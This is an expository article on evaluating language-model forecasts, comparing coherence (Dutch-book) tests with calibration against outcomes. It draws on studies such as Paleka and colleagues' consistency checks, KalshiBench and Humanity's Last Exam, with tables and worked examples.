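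On the logarithmic measure, the answers 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.010, and the answers 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057. The arbitrage profit is 0.05 for both pairs, since each total is 0.1 away from 1. The logarithmic measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where a change of a few percentage points can multiply the odds.

The frequentist measure tests whether sampling noise could explain a gap. It compares the gap with those expected from a forecaster that simulates the world 400 times for each question and reports how often the event occurs. A gap counts as a violation if such a forecaster would produce one that large only about one time in a hundred. For both measures, the threshold is close to the inconsistency of assigning 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its complement.

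The models were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview, all from 2024 and far weaker than the models of late 2026. The table shows results for the arbitrage measure on eight of the ten checks. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters had worse Brier scores.

| Check | o1-mini violations, platforms | o1-mini violations, news | Correlation, platforms | Correlation, news |
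|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Event and wider event | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "A and B" against A and B | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "A or B" against A and B | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Product rule, two events | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Product rule, three events | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Conditionals average to the whole | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
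| All ten checks together | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The product rule was the best guide to accuracy in both sets of questions. Greater coherence on negation, the most familiar test, went with better accuracy on the platform questions but worse on the news questions. The frequentist measure gave higher correlations for all ten checks together, 0.85 and 0.66.

These figures come from few forecasters. Paleka and colleagues list 15, several of which are the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. They left out any that did worse than always answering 0.5. Even if the remaining 14 or fewer were independent, the 95 percent interval for the correlation of 0.49 would run from about −0.05 to 0.81. The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of many, so it may be partly due to chance, but the same check's correlation of 0.71 on the other questions makes that less likely.

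### Repairing forecasts with further questions

If inconsistency causes inaccuracy, making forecasts consistent should make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini. For each question, their system generated a linked question and asked the model both. It then calculated the best adjustment under the logarithmic score to make the answers consistent, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. They repeated the process for up to four rounds.

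| Linked questions | Brier score after one round | Brier score after four rounds | Average violation after four rounds, all ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.030 |
| Negation | 0.204 | 0.201 | 0.046 |
| Paraphrase | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.026 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.188 | 0.202 | 0.031 |
| Conditionals on another event | 0.172 | 0.173 | 0.017 |

Repairing forecasts for negation reduced their average violation of the negation rule from 0.036 to 0.004. But the forecasts became less accurate, and their average violation of the two-event product rule more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.131. Repairs for paraphrases and conditionals improved accuracy slightly. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the repairs did not reliably improve accuracy.

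The theorem allows this because it guarantees a better total score only for the original and linked questions together. The system returned only the answer to the original question, which can get worse, as the probability of rain did when it moved from 0.9 to 0.8. If GPT-4o mini forecast negated questions less accurately, each repair would have moved a more accurate answer towards a less accurate one. Two paraphrases are more likely to be equally accurate, so combining their answers should cancel some of the error. The results fit this explanation but do not establish it. The guarantee also assumes that GPT-4o wrote exact negations, which it may not always have done.

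The repaired forecasts were not fully coherent either. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to its paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Repairing each answer with the next changes the first two to about 0.55 and 0.65, which still differ. Further rounds shrink such gaps, but the cost grows quickly. A single round of all ten checks takes 49 language model calls per question, and Paleka and colleagues estimated that four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question.

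### Training on outcomes

Another way to study the connection is to make a model more accurate and see whether it becomes more coherent. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from April 2025, on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. The questions were open-ended, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model gave an answer and a probability $q$ that it was right. Its reward was

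$$\begin{cases}1+1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer was right,}\\ -q^2 & \text{if it was wrong.}\end{cases}$$

The extra 1 for a right answer does not depend on $q$, so the model still does best by stating its actual probability. Without that 1, the model learned to answer "Unknown" with near-zero confidence about 40 percent of the time, and adding it reduced this to about 4 percent. The training also included 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, scored with the ordinary Brier score.

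The resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, scored better than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 new open-ended questions about events from May to August 2025. The reward did not depend on whether answers to linked questions were consistent, but the model also became more consistent on Paleka and colleagues' long-range test, which covers events up to 2028.

The size of this improvement is uncertain because the paper reports two figures. Its main text gives a 44 percent reduction in arbitrage violations, while its detailed results show the average falling from 0.031 to 0.026, or about 15 percent. Averaging the results for the ten separate checks gives the smaller reduction. For the frequentist measure, the main text gives a 19 percent reduction and the detailed results show 4 percent.

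Within that average, violations fell by 75 percent for "A and B" and by 67 percent for an event and a wider event that contains it, but rose by 46 percent for negation, from 0.043 to 0.063. Better forecasts should bring some improvement in coherence. If every answer is within 0.02 of the probability that a coherent, well-informed forecaster would give, the arbitrage profit cannot exceed 0.02. But a model can become more accurate on the questions it trains on without learning to treat their negations the same way.

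Other forecasting research uses consistency more directly. Andrews describes a 2025 system by Alur and colleagues in which a supervising agent reconciles conflicting forecasts of the same event, and a proposal by Lee and colleagues to reward consistency during training. Reconciling the forecasts gives the event a single probability, as the law of one price requires, but it may improve accuracy just by combining several estimates. Rewarding consistency alone is risky. When Dragonevskiy did so, half of the runs collapsed into uninformative answers.

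### Giving coherent people more weight

Researchers on human judgement have used coherence to decide whose forecasts to trust. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski and colleagues (2013) adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, then gave more weight to people whose answers needed less adjustment. This improved on a simple average by up to 30 percent.

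Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, describe the data and reanalyse them. Fifty-eight students judged four linked statements on each of 60 topics. One set stated that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. The probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin should add up to the probability for "either". If $\iota_i$ is the straight-line distance from person $i$'s answers to the nearest coherent ones, that person's weight is

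$$\omega_i=\left(\frac{\max(\iota)-\iota_i}{\max(\iota)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Suppose three people have distances of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 and assign a statement probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The simple average of the probabilities is 0.5. With $\beta=1$, the weights are 1, ⅔ and 0, and the weighted average is 0.68. With $\beta=10$, the second weight falls to 0.02, and the weighted average is almost exactly the first person's 0.8.

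The method also helps with people who answer 0.5 when they mean "I don't know", which a single answer doesn't reveal. Someone who gives 0.5 to Armstrong, to Aldrin and to "either" is incoherent, because the first two probabilities should add up to the third. The nearest coherent answers are ⅓, ⅓ and ⅔, and the method gives that person less weight.

*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang and colleagues, 2011) combined nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Weighting people by measures of their likely credibility made the combined forecasts more accurate than coherent adjustment without weights.

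Collins and colleagues give two reasons why such weighting can work. In some tasks, such as working out the chance of a disease from a test result, the correct answer follows from the rules of probability, so breaking the rules causes errors directly. In other tasks, coherence is a sign of knowledge. Someone who knows that Armstrong was the first person to walk on the moon will give a probability of 1 to Armstrong, 0 to Aldrin and 1 to "either", and will be coherent without trying.

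Coherence is an imperfect sign of knowledge. Collins and colleagues found that weighting judgements strongly by coherence sometimes made the combined judgement worse, and that coherence on one task was of limited use for predicting accuracy on another. Coherence was also less useful when the questions were asked in a way that made it easy to achieve. The same problem could arise when a language model answers a whole panel in one query, because it can make its answers fit together without knowing any more about the events.

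### What else could explain the correlation

Coherence and accuracy may correlate across models because generally capable models have more of both. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. For comparison, they correlated the models' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge. The correlations were 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions, against 0.62 and 0.49 for the combined arbitrage measure. With so few forecasters, these differences are too small to show that consistency predicts accuracy beyond what general ability predicts.

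The rank correlation of 0.91 that Andrews and Sarkar found has two further possible explanations. Incoherence itself raises the Brier score, by at least 0.0028 for Mistral Small 3.2, so part of the correlation is arithmetic. Memory could also contribute, because several models' training data extended past the test dates, and a model that remembered every outcome would be perfectly accurate and perfectly coherent. But memory probably mattered little, since even the best model's Brier score was close to the score expected from someone who knew only how often each range occurs.

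Nor does a ranking of models show which of one model's answers to trust. In this invented example, each model answers questions about popular misconceptions and about sports results:

| | Misconceptions: arbitrage profit | Misconceptions: Brier score | Sports: arbitrage profit | Sports: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

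Model A is more coherent and more accurate than model B on both topics. But each model is more coherent on the topic where it is less accurate, because it repeats the same misconceptions consistently. A user who trusted a model more on the topic where it was more coherent would therefore get less accurate answers. Paleka and colleagues cite a study by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between accuracy and consistency across paraphrases on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

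A direct test would measure coherence and accuracy on many panels answered by the same model, and compare panels of similar difficulty. It would also have to cover the kind of forecast the tester wants to judge by coherence. Paleka and colleagues hope to judge forecasts for 2028 by their consistency, but their correlations come from questions that resolved within a few months. A model could be accurate about next month because it draws on recent news, which would help much less with events several years away.

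## When is calibration the better test?

Calibration is the better test once outcomes are known, because it can reveal errors that a coherence test misses, such as a false claim to which a model consistently gives a high probability. Nobody can grade forecasts for 2028 yet, so a tester judges them by their coherence. Calibration is also better when questions have no logical link, since any probabilities for such questions are coherent.

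### Forecasts of mathematical success

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of resolving. The model gave each one a probability of success and then worked on them for about three weeks. Solving one conjecture usually implies nothing about solving another, so a coherence test would have had almost no relations between the probabilities to check.

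Khaitan and colleagues removed problems that someone had already solved or that had no clear statement, which left 87. The model had given these an average probability of 0.617, and it solved nine of them, or 10.3 percent.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60 to 0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
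| 0.80 to 0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The calibration error was 0.513, and the Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 0.5. The gap between the stated probabilities and the results is miscalibration even though the model had selected problems it rated highly, because calibrated probabilities match the frequencies at every level. Khaitan and colleagues did not fix the effort per problem, so another campaign might have solved more, but it would have been very unlikely to solve the 54 that the stated probabilities implied.

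The probabilities were still useful for choosing problems. Four of the 17 problems rated 0.75 or higher were solved, compared with five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714. This evidence is weaker than the evidence of overconfidence, because it rests on nine successes and some of the problems had similar proofs.

### Relying on an answer or passing it on

Someone who acts on a probability needs it to match how often the event occurs. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* illustrates this with a bank that uses a model's probability of default to decide whom to lend to. If a repaid loan earns 10 and a default costs 90, the expected profit at a default probability of $p$ is

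$$10(1-p)-90p=10-100p,$$

so the bank should lend when $p$ is below 0.1. With a calibrated model, it can set this threshold without any record of past defaults. If 20 percent of the borrowers given 0.08 actually default, the bank loses an average of 10 on each of those loans, even if the model gives every borrower a coherent 0.92 chance of repaying.

Deciding which answers to pass to a person also requires discrimination. Each model in the next table is right half the time and gives one probability for half of its answers and a lower one for the rest. The user keeps the answers with the higher probability and sends the others to an expert.

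| Stated probabilities | Share right in each half | Calibrated | Accuracy of the answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | yes | 50% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | yes | 60% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 | yes | 80% |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.2 | no | 80% |

The overconfident model in the last row separates right from wrong answers as well as the model above it. But its stated probabilities average 0.8, so a user who trusted them and wanted 80 percent accuracy would keep every answer, and half would be wrong. With outcome labels, the user could see where to set the threshold for keeping an answer.

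Even a calibrated probability may not be enough if the user knows something the model doesn't. *calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024) makes this point about human experts. An infection might occur in 30 percent of patients with certain test results, but a doctor who has also seen a rash may have good reason to estimate a higher probability. The usefulness of a calibrated prediction also depends on the decision. *calibration for everyone and every decision maybe* (2024) compares two equally calibrated predictors, each informative about only one of two quantities. If those quantities were rain and wind, a farmer and a sailor might prefer different predictors.

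### When labels are cheap

A company that filters spam can label a few hundred emails in an afternoon. *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) argues for doing so because calibration is a property of a model and a dataset together. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities, gives the same answer to the same email whichever company receives it. If 70 percent of the emails given 0.7 are spam at one company and 40 percent at another, Jev is calibrated at that level only for the first. A coherence test can't distinguish the two companies if both send Jev the same emails.

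Molas also cites a user's report that Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 chance of landing heads, an error that a few dozen tosses would expose.

Molas suggests Platt scaling as a remedy, which passes the model's scores through an S-shaped curve fitted to labelled examples. This can correct probabilities that are generally too high or too low. It normally leaves their order unchanged, so it can't improve poor discrimination.

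### How well calibrated are recent models?

Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 difficult questions from academic experts. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, each model states its confidence in its answers, and the calibration error is the square root of the mean squared gap. The highest accuracy is 54.8 percent, with a calibration error of 39 percentage points. The entry in second place has an accuracy of 46.5 percent and an error of only 20. An encyclopedia article on the exam, *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives figures for some earlier models:

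| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |

The sum in the last column helps to interpret the errors. If a model always states the same confidence, its error is the gap between that confidence and its accuracy. For an overconfident model, the sum is therefore the constant confidence that would produce its accuracy and error, and the model's average confidence cannot be higher than this. The current leader's sum is 94, so its lower error could come entirely from being right more often. The second-placed model's sum is about 67, so it must have expressed much more doubt.

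The exam also makes models look worse than they would on ordinary questions, because its organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. A model that was calibrated on all the submitted questions could look overconfident on the accepted ones. Some of the exam's reference answers may also be wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30 percent of those for text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

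Calibration errors can be much smaller on routine work. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports median errors over 15 tasks of 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. Jev's median of 0.157 was better than those of 16 of the 19 language models in the comparison. But its error on a task about empathy was 0.538, so a good median doesn't guarantee usable probabilities on every task.

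*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 multiple-choice questions, which were kept private to prevent memorisation. The questions cover spatial reasoning, arithmetic, exact words from books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 0.25 has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, while a person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

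These scores also reflect discrimination. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7 percent of the time, so it would have scored only 0.143 by always stating a probability of 0.827.

Agents that search for answers can be badly overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six labs stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 120 of 167 wrong answers, or 72 percent. This figure alone doesn't prove miscalibration. If a calibrated model gives 900 answers a confidence of 90 and another 100 answers a confidence of 50, about 90 of the first group and 50 of the second will be wrong, so about 64 percent of its wrong answers will have a confidence of 90. The stronger evidence is that answers given a confidence of 90 to 100 were right far less than 90 percent of the time.

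A model's measured calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. A model whose confidence hardly changes with difficulty would show this pattern, and a tester could make it look overconfident or underconfident by choosing hard or easy questions.

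Developers could publish such measurements with each release, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reviewed reports on nine model families, argues that they do so too rarely. Some reports describe related behaviour instead. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic also found that, on factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each answer came with a calibrated probability, users could decide how probable an answer must be before they rely on it.

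### KalshiBench and a misread number

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts on future events. All the questions closed after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the outcomes. Each model answered "yes" or "no" and then gave a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer was "yes".

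The calibration error was 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Nel concludes that more reasoning makes calibration worse. But GPT-5.2 answered "yes" only 69 times, while the numbers it gave, read as probabilities of "yes", were 0.5 or higher 299 times. It seems to have stated its confidence in whichever answer it chose. When it answered "no" with a confidence of 95, the calculation would have counted this as a 0.95 probability of "yes".

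| Model | Answered "yes" | Gave "yes" 0.5 or more | Reported calibration error | Average confidence in own answer minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 0.120 | 0.045 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 0.284 | 0.094 |
| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | 0.298 | 0.123 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | 0.297 | 0.160 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 299 | 0.395 | 0.148 |

Four of the five models seem to have misread the instruction at least some of the time. In the last column, a stated 10 counts as 90 percent confidence in "no", which largely avoids the problem. All five models were still overconfident by this measure, but GPT-5.2 was no longer the worst. The results therefore give little support to the claim about reasoning. In the study by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 with low reasoning effort and about 0.12 with standard or high effort.

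Claude Opus 4.5's figure is more reliable, but part of it is noise. With 300 questions in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who stated the same probabilities would still have an average calibration error of about 0.06 by chance. Claude's Brier score of 0.227 was only slightly better than the 0.24 it would have received by always stating the overall share of "yes" outcomes.

### What calibration training teaches

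Labels can also be used to train a model to estimate its own accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, did this with ten small open-weight models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. They trained each model, with an added output called a probe, to predict the probability it would give to the correct option, then tested it on topics left out of training.

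Before training, the confidence that models stated in words had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's correlation with accuracy was 0.73. Some of the improvement could come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of asking for it in words, rather than from training.

On questions close to the training data, their confidence followed accuracy. On more distant questions, it followed how concentrated their answers were. If a model gives option $k$ a probability of $r_k$ and there are $M$ options, Yax and colleagues measure this concentration by

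$$1+\frac{\sum_k r_k\ln r_k}{\ln M}.$$

Concentration is 0 when the model gives all options equal probability and 1 when it gives one option all the probability. A model that gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of three others, including the right one, has a concentration of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01.

On medical topics left out of training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence never fell below 25 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing, even on the many questions where the model did worse than that because it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.99. When models trained on arithmetic faced questions in science or medicine, their confidence followed concentration again.

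Calibration training may therefore not teach a model to detect its confident mistakes on unfamiliar subjects. Finding those mistakes requires labelled questions on the same subjects. Larger models that reason before answering might learn more from such training, but Yax and colleagues did not test this.

### Groups, bins and missing labels

A model's errors in different subjects can cancel out when its answers are pooled. If a model gives 0.7 to all its answers in medicine and history, and is right 50 percent of the time in medicine and 90 percent in history, it is calibrated on an equal mix of the two. Scoring each subject separately reveals these errors but requires more labels for the same precision. If 100 answers receive 0.7, the observed frequency typically has a sampling error of about 5 percentage points. Splitting them evenly among ten subjects raises the error to about 14 points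 for each subject.

The tester must define the groups without using the outcomes. Matta and colleagues point out that a calibrated model is miscalibrated on the questions it answers wrongly. Any forecaster who gives those wrong answers a positive probability has the same result, so it is not a sign of a defect. Miscalibration on a subject or a type of user is a sign of one, because a user can identify those cases in advance.

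Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a model gives half of its answers a stated probability of 0.82 and gets 92 percent of them right, and gives the other half 0.88 and gets 78 percent right. With ten equal-width bins, all the answers fall between 0.8 and 0.9, where the average probability and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the calibration error is zero. With 20 bins, the two groups fall into different bins and the error is 0.10. The Brier score avoids this problem because it doesn't use bins.

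When a model rates its own answers, it also influences how often it is right, so it can get a perfect score on a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, while getting every answer wrong. In Matta and colleagues' results, LLaMA-3.2-3B apparently gave every answer a probability of 0 and was always wrong. Its calibration error was 0.000, and its Brier score would also have been perfect. Accuracy therefore has to be reported alongside either measure. For a similar reason, Chandak and colleagues had to reward right answers separately during training.

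None of these remedies helps when there are no labels. As Kato notes, outcomes may arrive weeks later or never, some questions have no single right answer, and people write new questions faster than anyone can label them. Private questions and questions about future events prevent memorisation, but private questions can leak, and questions about future events can't be scored until the outcomes are known.

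### Both tests on the same answers

Matta and colleagues present their study as evidence that calibration is not enough. They tested Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model, and elicited its probabilities in three ways: confidence stated in words, the probability of "true", and agreement among 16 sampled answers. They measured calibration, discrimination and normalisation on 1,500 factual questions, and conjunction on two-step questions.

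| Measure | Confidence in words | Probability of "true" | Sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |
| Normalisation gap | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| Conjunction gap | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |

The normalisation gap is the distance between 1 and the sum of the probabilities for the different answers a model gave to one question. If the model gives six different answers in its 16 attempts and assigns each a probability of 1, the gap is 5. At most one of the six can be right, so the probabilities are both incoherent and badly calibrated. For sample agreement, the gap is always 0 because the shares add up to 1, so it can't be used to assess the model.

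A model can have a normalisation gap and still be coherent. LLaMA-3.2-3B had a gap of exactly 1, because its probabilities added up to 0. But a model can coherently give a probability of 0 to every answer it has named if it gives a probability of 1 to the right answer being something else. A Dutch book is possible here only if the probabilities add up to more than 1.

According to the abstract, widely used methods violate coherence "despite appearing well-calibrated". But in this experiment, the two methods with large normalisation gaps also had the worst calibration errors. Their answers crowded near 0 or 1 (saturation). A model that always stated 1 and was right 22 percent of the time would have a calibration error of 0.778. Elsewhere in the paper, Matta and colleagues say that the good calibration reported in earlier work did not hold in their setup.

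Saturation helped confidence expressed in words pass one of the coherence tests, the conjunction test. This test compares the probability for a two-step question with the product of the probabilities for its steps. If all three probabilities are close to 1, they satisfy the product rule whether or not the answers are right. Calibration exposed the problem with these answers.

Another comparison does support Matta and colleagues' wider point. Nemotron-Llama-3.1-70B is a version of Llama-3.1-70B trained further on human preferences. When confidence was measured by sample agreement, its calibration error was lower than the original's, 0.325 against 0.365. But its AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, so its confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

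### An entailment that can fail

Matta and colleagues found that the model was less confident on the logically easier question 31 percent of the time. They measured confidence by how often its sampled answers agreed, using two-step questions such as "What is the capital of the country where this person was born?" For the easier version, the tester gives the model the correct birth country and asks only for its capital. They assume that a model that answers the full question correctly will also answer the second step correctly, so it should never be more confident about the full question.

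This assumption fails when the model is wrong about the first step. For example, a person may have been born in Kazakhstan when the model gives a probability of 0.95 that they were born in France. It answers the full question with "Paris" and gives this answer 0.95. When the tester asks for the capital of Kazakhstan, the model splits its probability between Astana and Almaty and gives Astana 0.6. The study would count a violation of 0.35, but the two probabilities are coherent, because if the person was born in France, "Paris" is right whatever the capital of Kazakhstan is.

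The conjunction test has the same flaw. It would multiply the model's probability of Kazakhstan, at most 0.05, by 0.6 and compare the result, at most 0.03, with 0.95. The product rule does not require the two numbers to match, because the probability of "Paris" comes from the possibility that the person was born in France. A correct test would add up such products over all possible birth countries.

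An appendix instead describes each pair as the full question and its first step, but the expected relation between their probabilities can fail here too. For example, a model might be unsure whether someone was born in France or Germany but certain that the person's birth country uses the euro.

Sampling noise could add more apparent violations. If a model's true share is 0.75 for both questions, and the tester draws 16 answers to each, the full question will have the higher share about 42 percent of the time. Matta and colleagues argue that noise doesn't explain the inconsistencies they found, because these grew when they increased the number of samples from 4 to 16. But they ran that check on paraphrases, not on the two-step questions.

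Some of the violations may be real, but the 31 percent therefore does not measure how often the model is incoherent. A better test would keep only the questions on which the model is almost certain of the correct first step, and allow for sampling noise. Selecting those questions requires an answer key, so this coherence test would depend on labels too.

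## What can a coherence test not detect?

A coherence test uses only a model's answers and the logical relations between the events in the panel, so it cannot detect a failure that leaves the answers consistent, however serious. Outcome labels, observed choices or further questions can reveal most of these failures.

### Consistent mistakes and changes in the world

Suppose a model overestimates how much share prices move. On Andrews and Sarkar's panel, it assigns probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30 to the four ranges of the next-day return, and adds these up correctly for the other ten events. If returns follow a standard bell curve, the true frequencies are about 0.16, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.16. The arbitrage profit is still zero, because the error carries through consistently to all the linked answers. But the model's expected Brier score is about 0.022 worse than that of someone who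 knows the true frequencies, which is more than the 0.019 gap between the best and worst of Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models.

A coherence test misses such an error however large it is, as Kato points out. Dragonevskiy gives the example of a coherent flat-earther, against whom no bettor can make a Dutch book from logic alone. Outcome labels would quickly reveal the error about share prices. The model gives a probability of 0.40 to a return between −1 and 1, which occurs on about 68 percent of days. Over 100 days, the observed frequency would typically be within 5 percentage points of 68 percent, well above the model's 40 percent.

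A coherence test also can't detect a change in the world that leaves a model's answers the same. Suppose a bank's model estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent, and its estimates average 0.05, which matches the true rate. Criminals then find a new method that doubles the fraud rate without changing the model's inputs. The model's answers don't change, so neither does the arbitrage profit available from them. Calibration results from before the change would be just as misleading, so the bank needs new labels. If it investigated 200 new payments, it would find about 20 frauds instead of 10, which would usually be enough to reveal the problem.

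### Events outside the panel

A model can be coherent on one panel of questions and incoherent once the tester adds another question. Suppose it gives 0.7 to share A rising and 0.6 to share B rising. These answers cannot conflict, because neither event constrains the other. The tester can use a linear program to find that, given these answers, the probability of both shares rising must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. If the model then gives 0.1 to both rising, a bettor can guarantee a profit of about 0.067.

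The wider this range is, the more the panel has left open. An answer of 0.3 would imply that the shares tend to move in opposite directions, while 0.6 would imply that A always rises when B does. Both answers are coherent, so only outcomes can show which is closer to the truth.

A wider panel reduces this blind spot but can't remove it, because there is always another event to ask about. The tester can also keep some events secret and add them at random. This is especially useful if the developer has trained the model on the published panel.

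### Ignorance and interval probabilities

A coherence test can't detect whether a model has good grounds for a probability. For example, a model might give 0.5 to a fair coin landing heads and also to an unfamiliar claim, such as that a certain village has more than 400 inhabitants. The coin's fairness justifies the first number, but nothing justifies the second. If the model also gives 0.5 to the negation of each, all four answers are coherent. A calibration test doesn't distinguish the two cases either if about half of such unfamiliar claims are true.

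Conditional questions can sometimes show whether a stated probability of 0.5 reflects knowledge or ignorance. For example, a tester could ask for the probability that a coin lands heads after ten heads in a row. The answer should be 0.5 if the coin is known to be fair, but 11/12, or about 0.92, if every possible bias seemed equally likely before the first flip. This works less well for a single claim about a village, because it is unclear which evidence the tester should suppose.

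The statistician Peter Walley developed an alternative in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), in which the forecaster states an interval instead of a single number. The lower end is the highest price at which the forecaster would buy a ticket on the event, and the upper end is the lowest price at which it would sell one. Both ends are 0.5 for the fair coin, while for the village they might be 0.1 and 0.9. Critics of the Dutch book argument reject its assumption that one price must be fair for both buying and selling, and Walley's intervals do not require that assumption.

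A Dutch book test still works on probability intervals. Dragonevskiy restates Walley's result that a bettor can guarantee a profit if and only if no coherent set of probabilities fits inside all the intervals.

| Interval for rain | Interval for no rain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.6 | No Dutch book, since 0.5 and 0.5 fit |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.6 | The model buys both tickets for 1.10 and collects 1 |

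One interval can also narrow another. In the first row, the probability of no rain is at most 0.6, so the probability of rain is at least 0.4, and the lower end of its interval can rise from 0.3 to 0.4. A linear program finds all such improvements.

A model can avoid every Dutch book by giving each event a probability interval from 0 to 1. Judging whether its intervals are wider than necessary or too narrow to be trusted requires labels. Dragonevskiy proposes a training method that rewards narrow intervals but lets bettors profit when an interval is narrower than the evidence supports. Dragonevskiy conjectures that the widths would settle at the model's real uncertainty, but has not yet trained a model to state intervals.

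### Arithmetic in place of judgement

When a tester asks about an event and its negation in one query, the model can guess 0.73 for the event and subtract that from 1 to get the probability of the negation. A guess of 0.03 would also pass. To pass the full share panel in one query, a model only needs to choose four numbers that add up to 1 and work out the rest by addition. The near-zero profit of GPT-OSS-120B under these conditions is therefore mostly evidence that it can do this arithmetic.

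Separate sessions make the test harder because the model has to give compatible estimates without seeing its earlier answers. But it can still do this by following a simple rule. A model that always counted the past returns in a range correctly and divided by 60 would be perfectly coherent across sessions, even if it ignored all other relevant information. So would a model that applied the same bell curve to every share, regardless of the share's past returns. Asher and Bhar's remedy for negation calculates the second probability from the first, which guarantees that the model passes the negation part of the test even in separate sessions.

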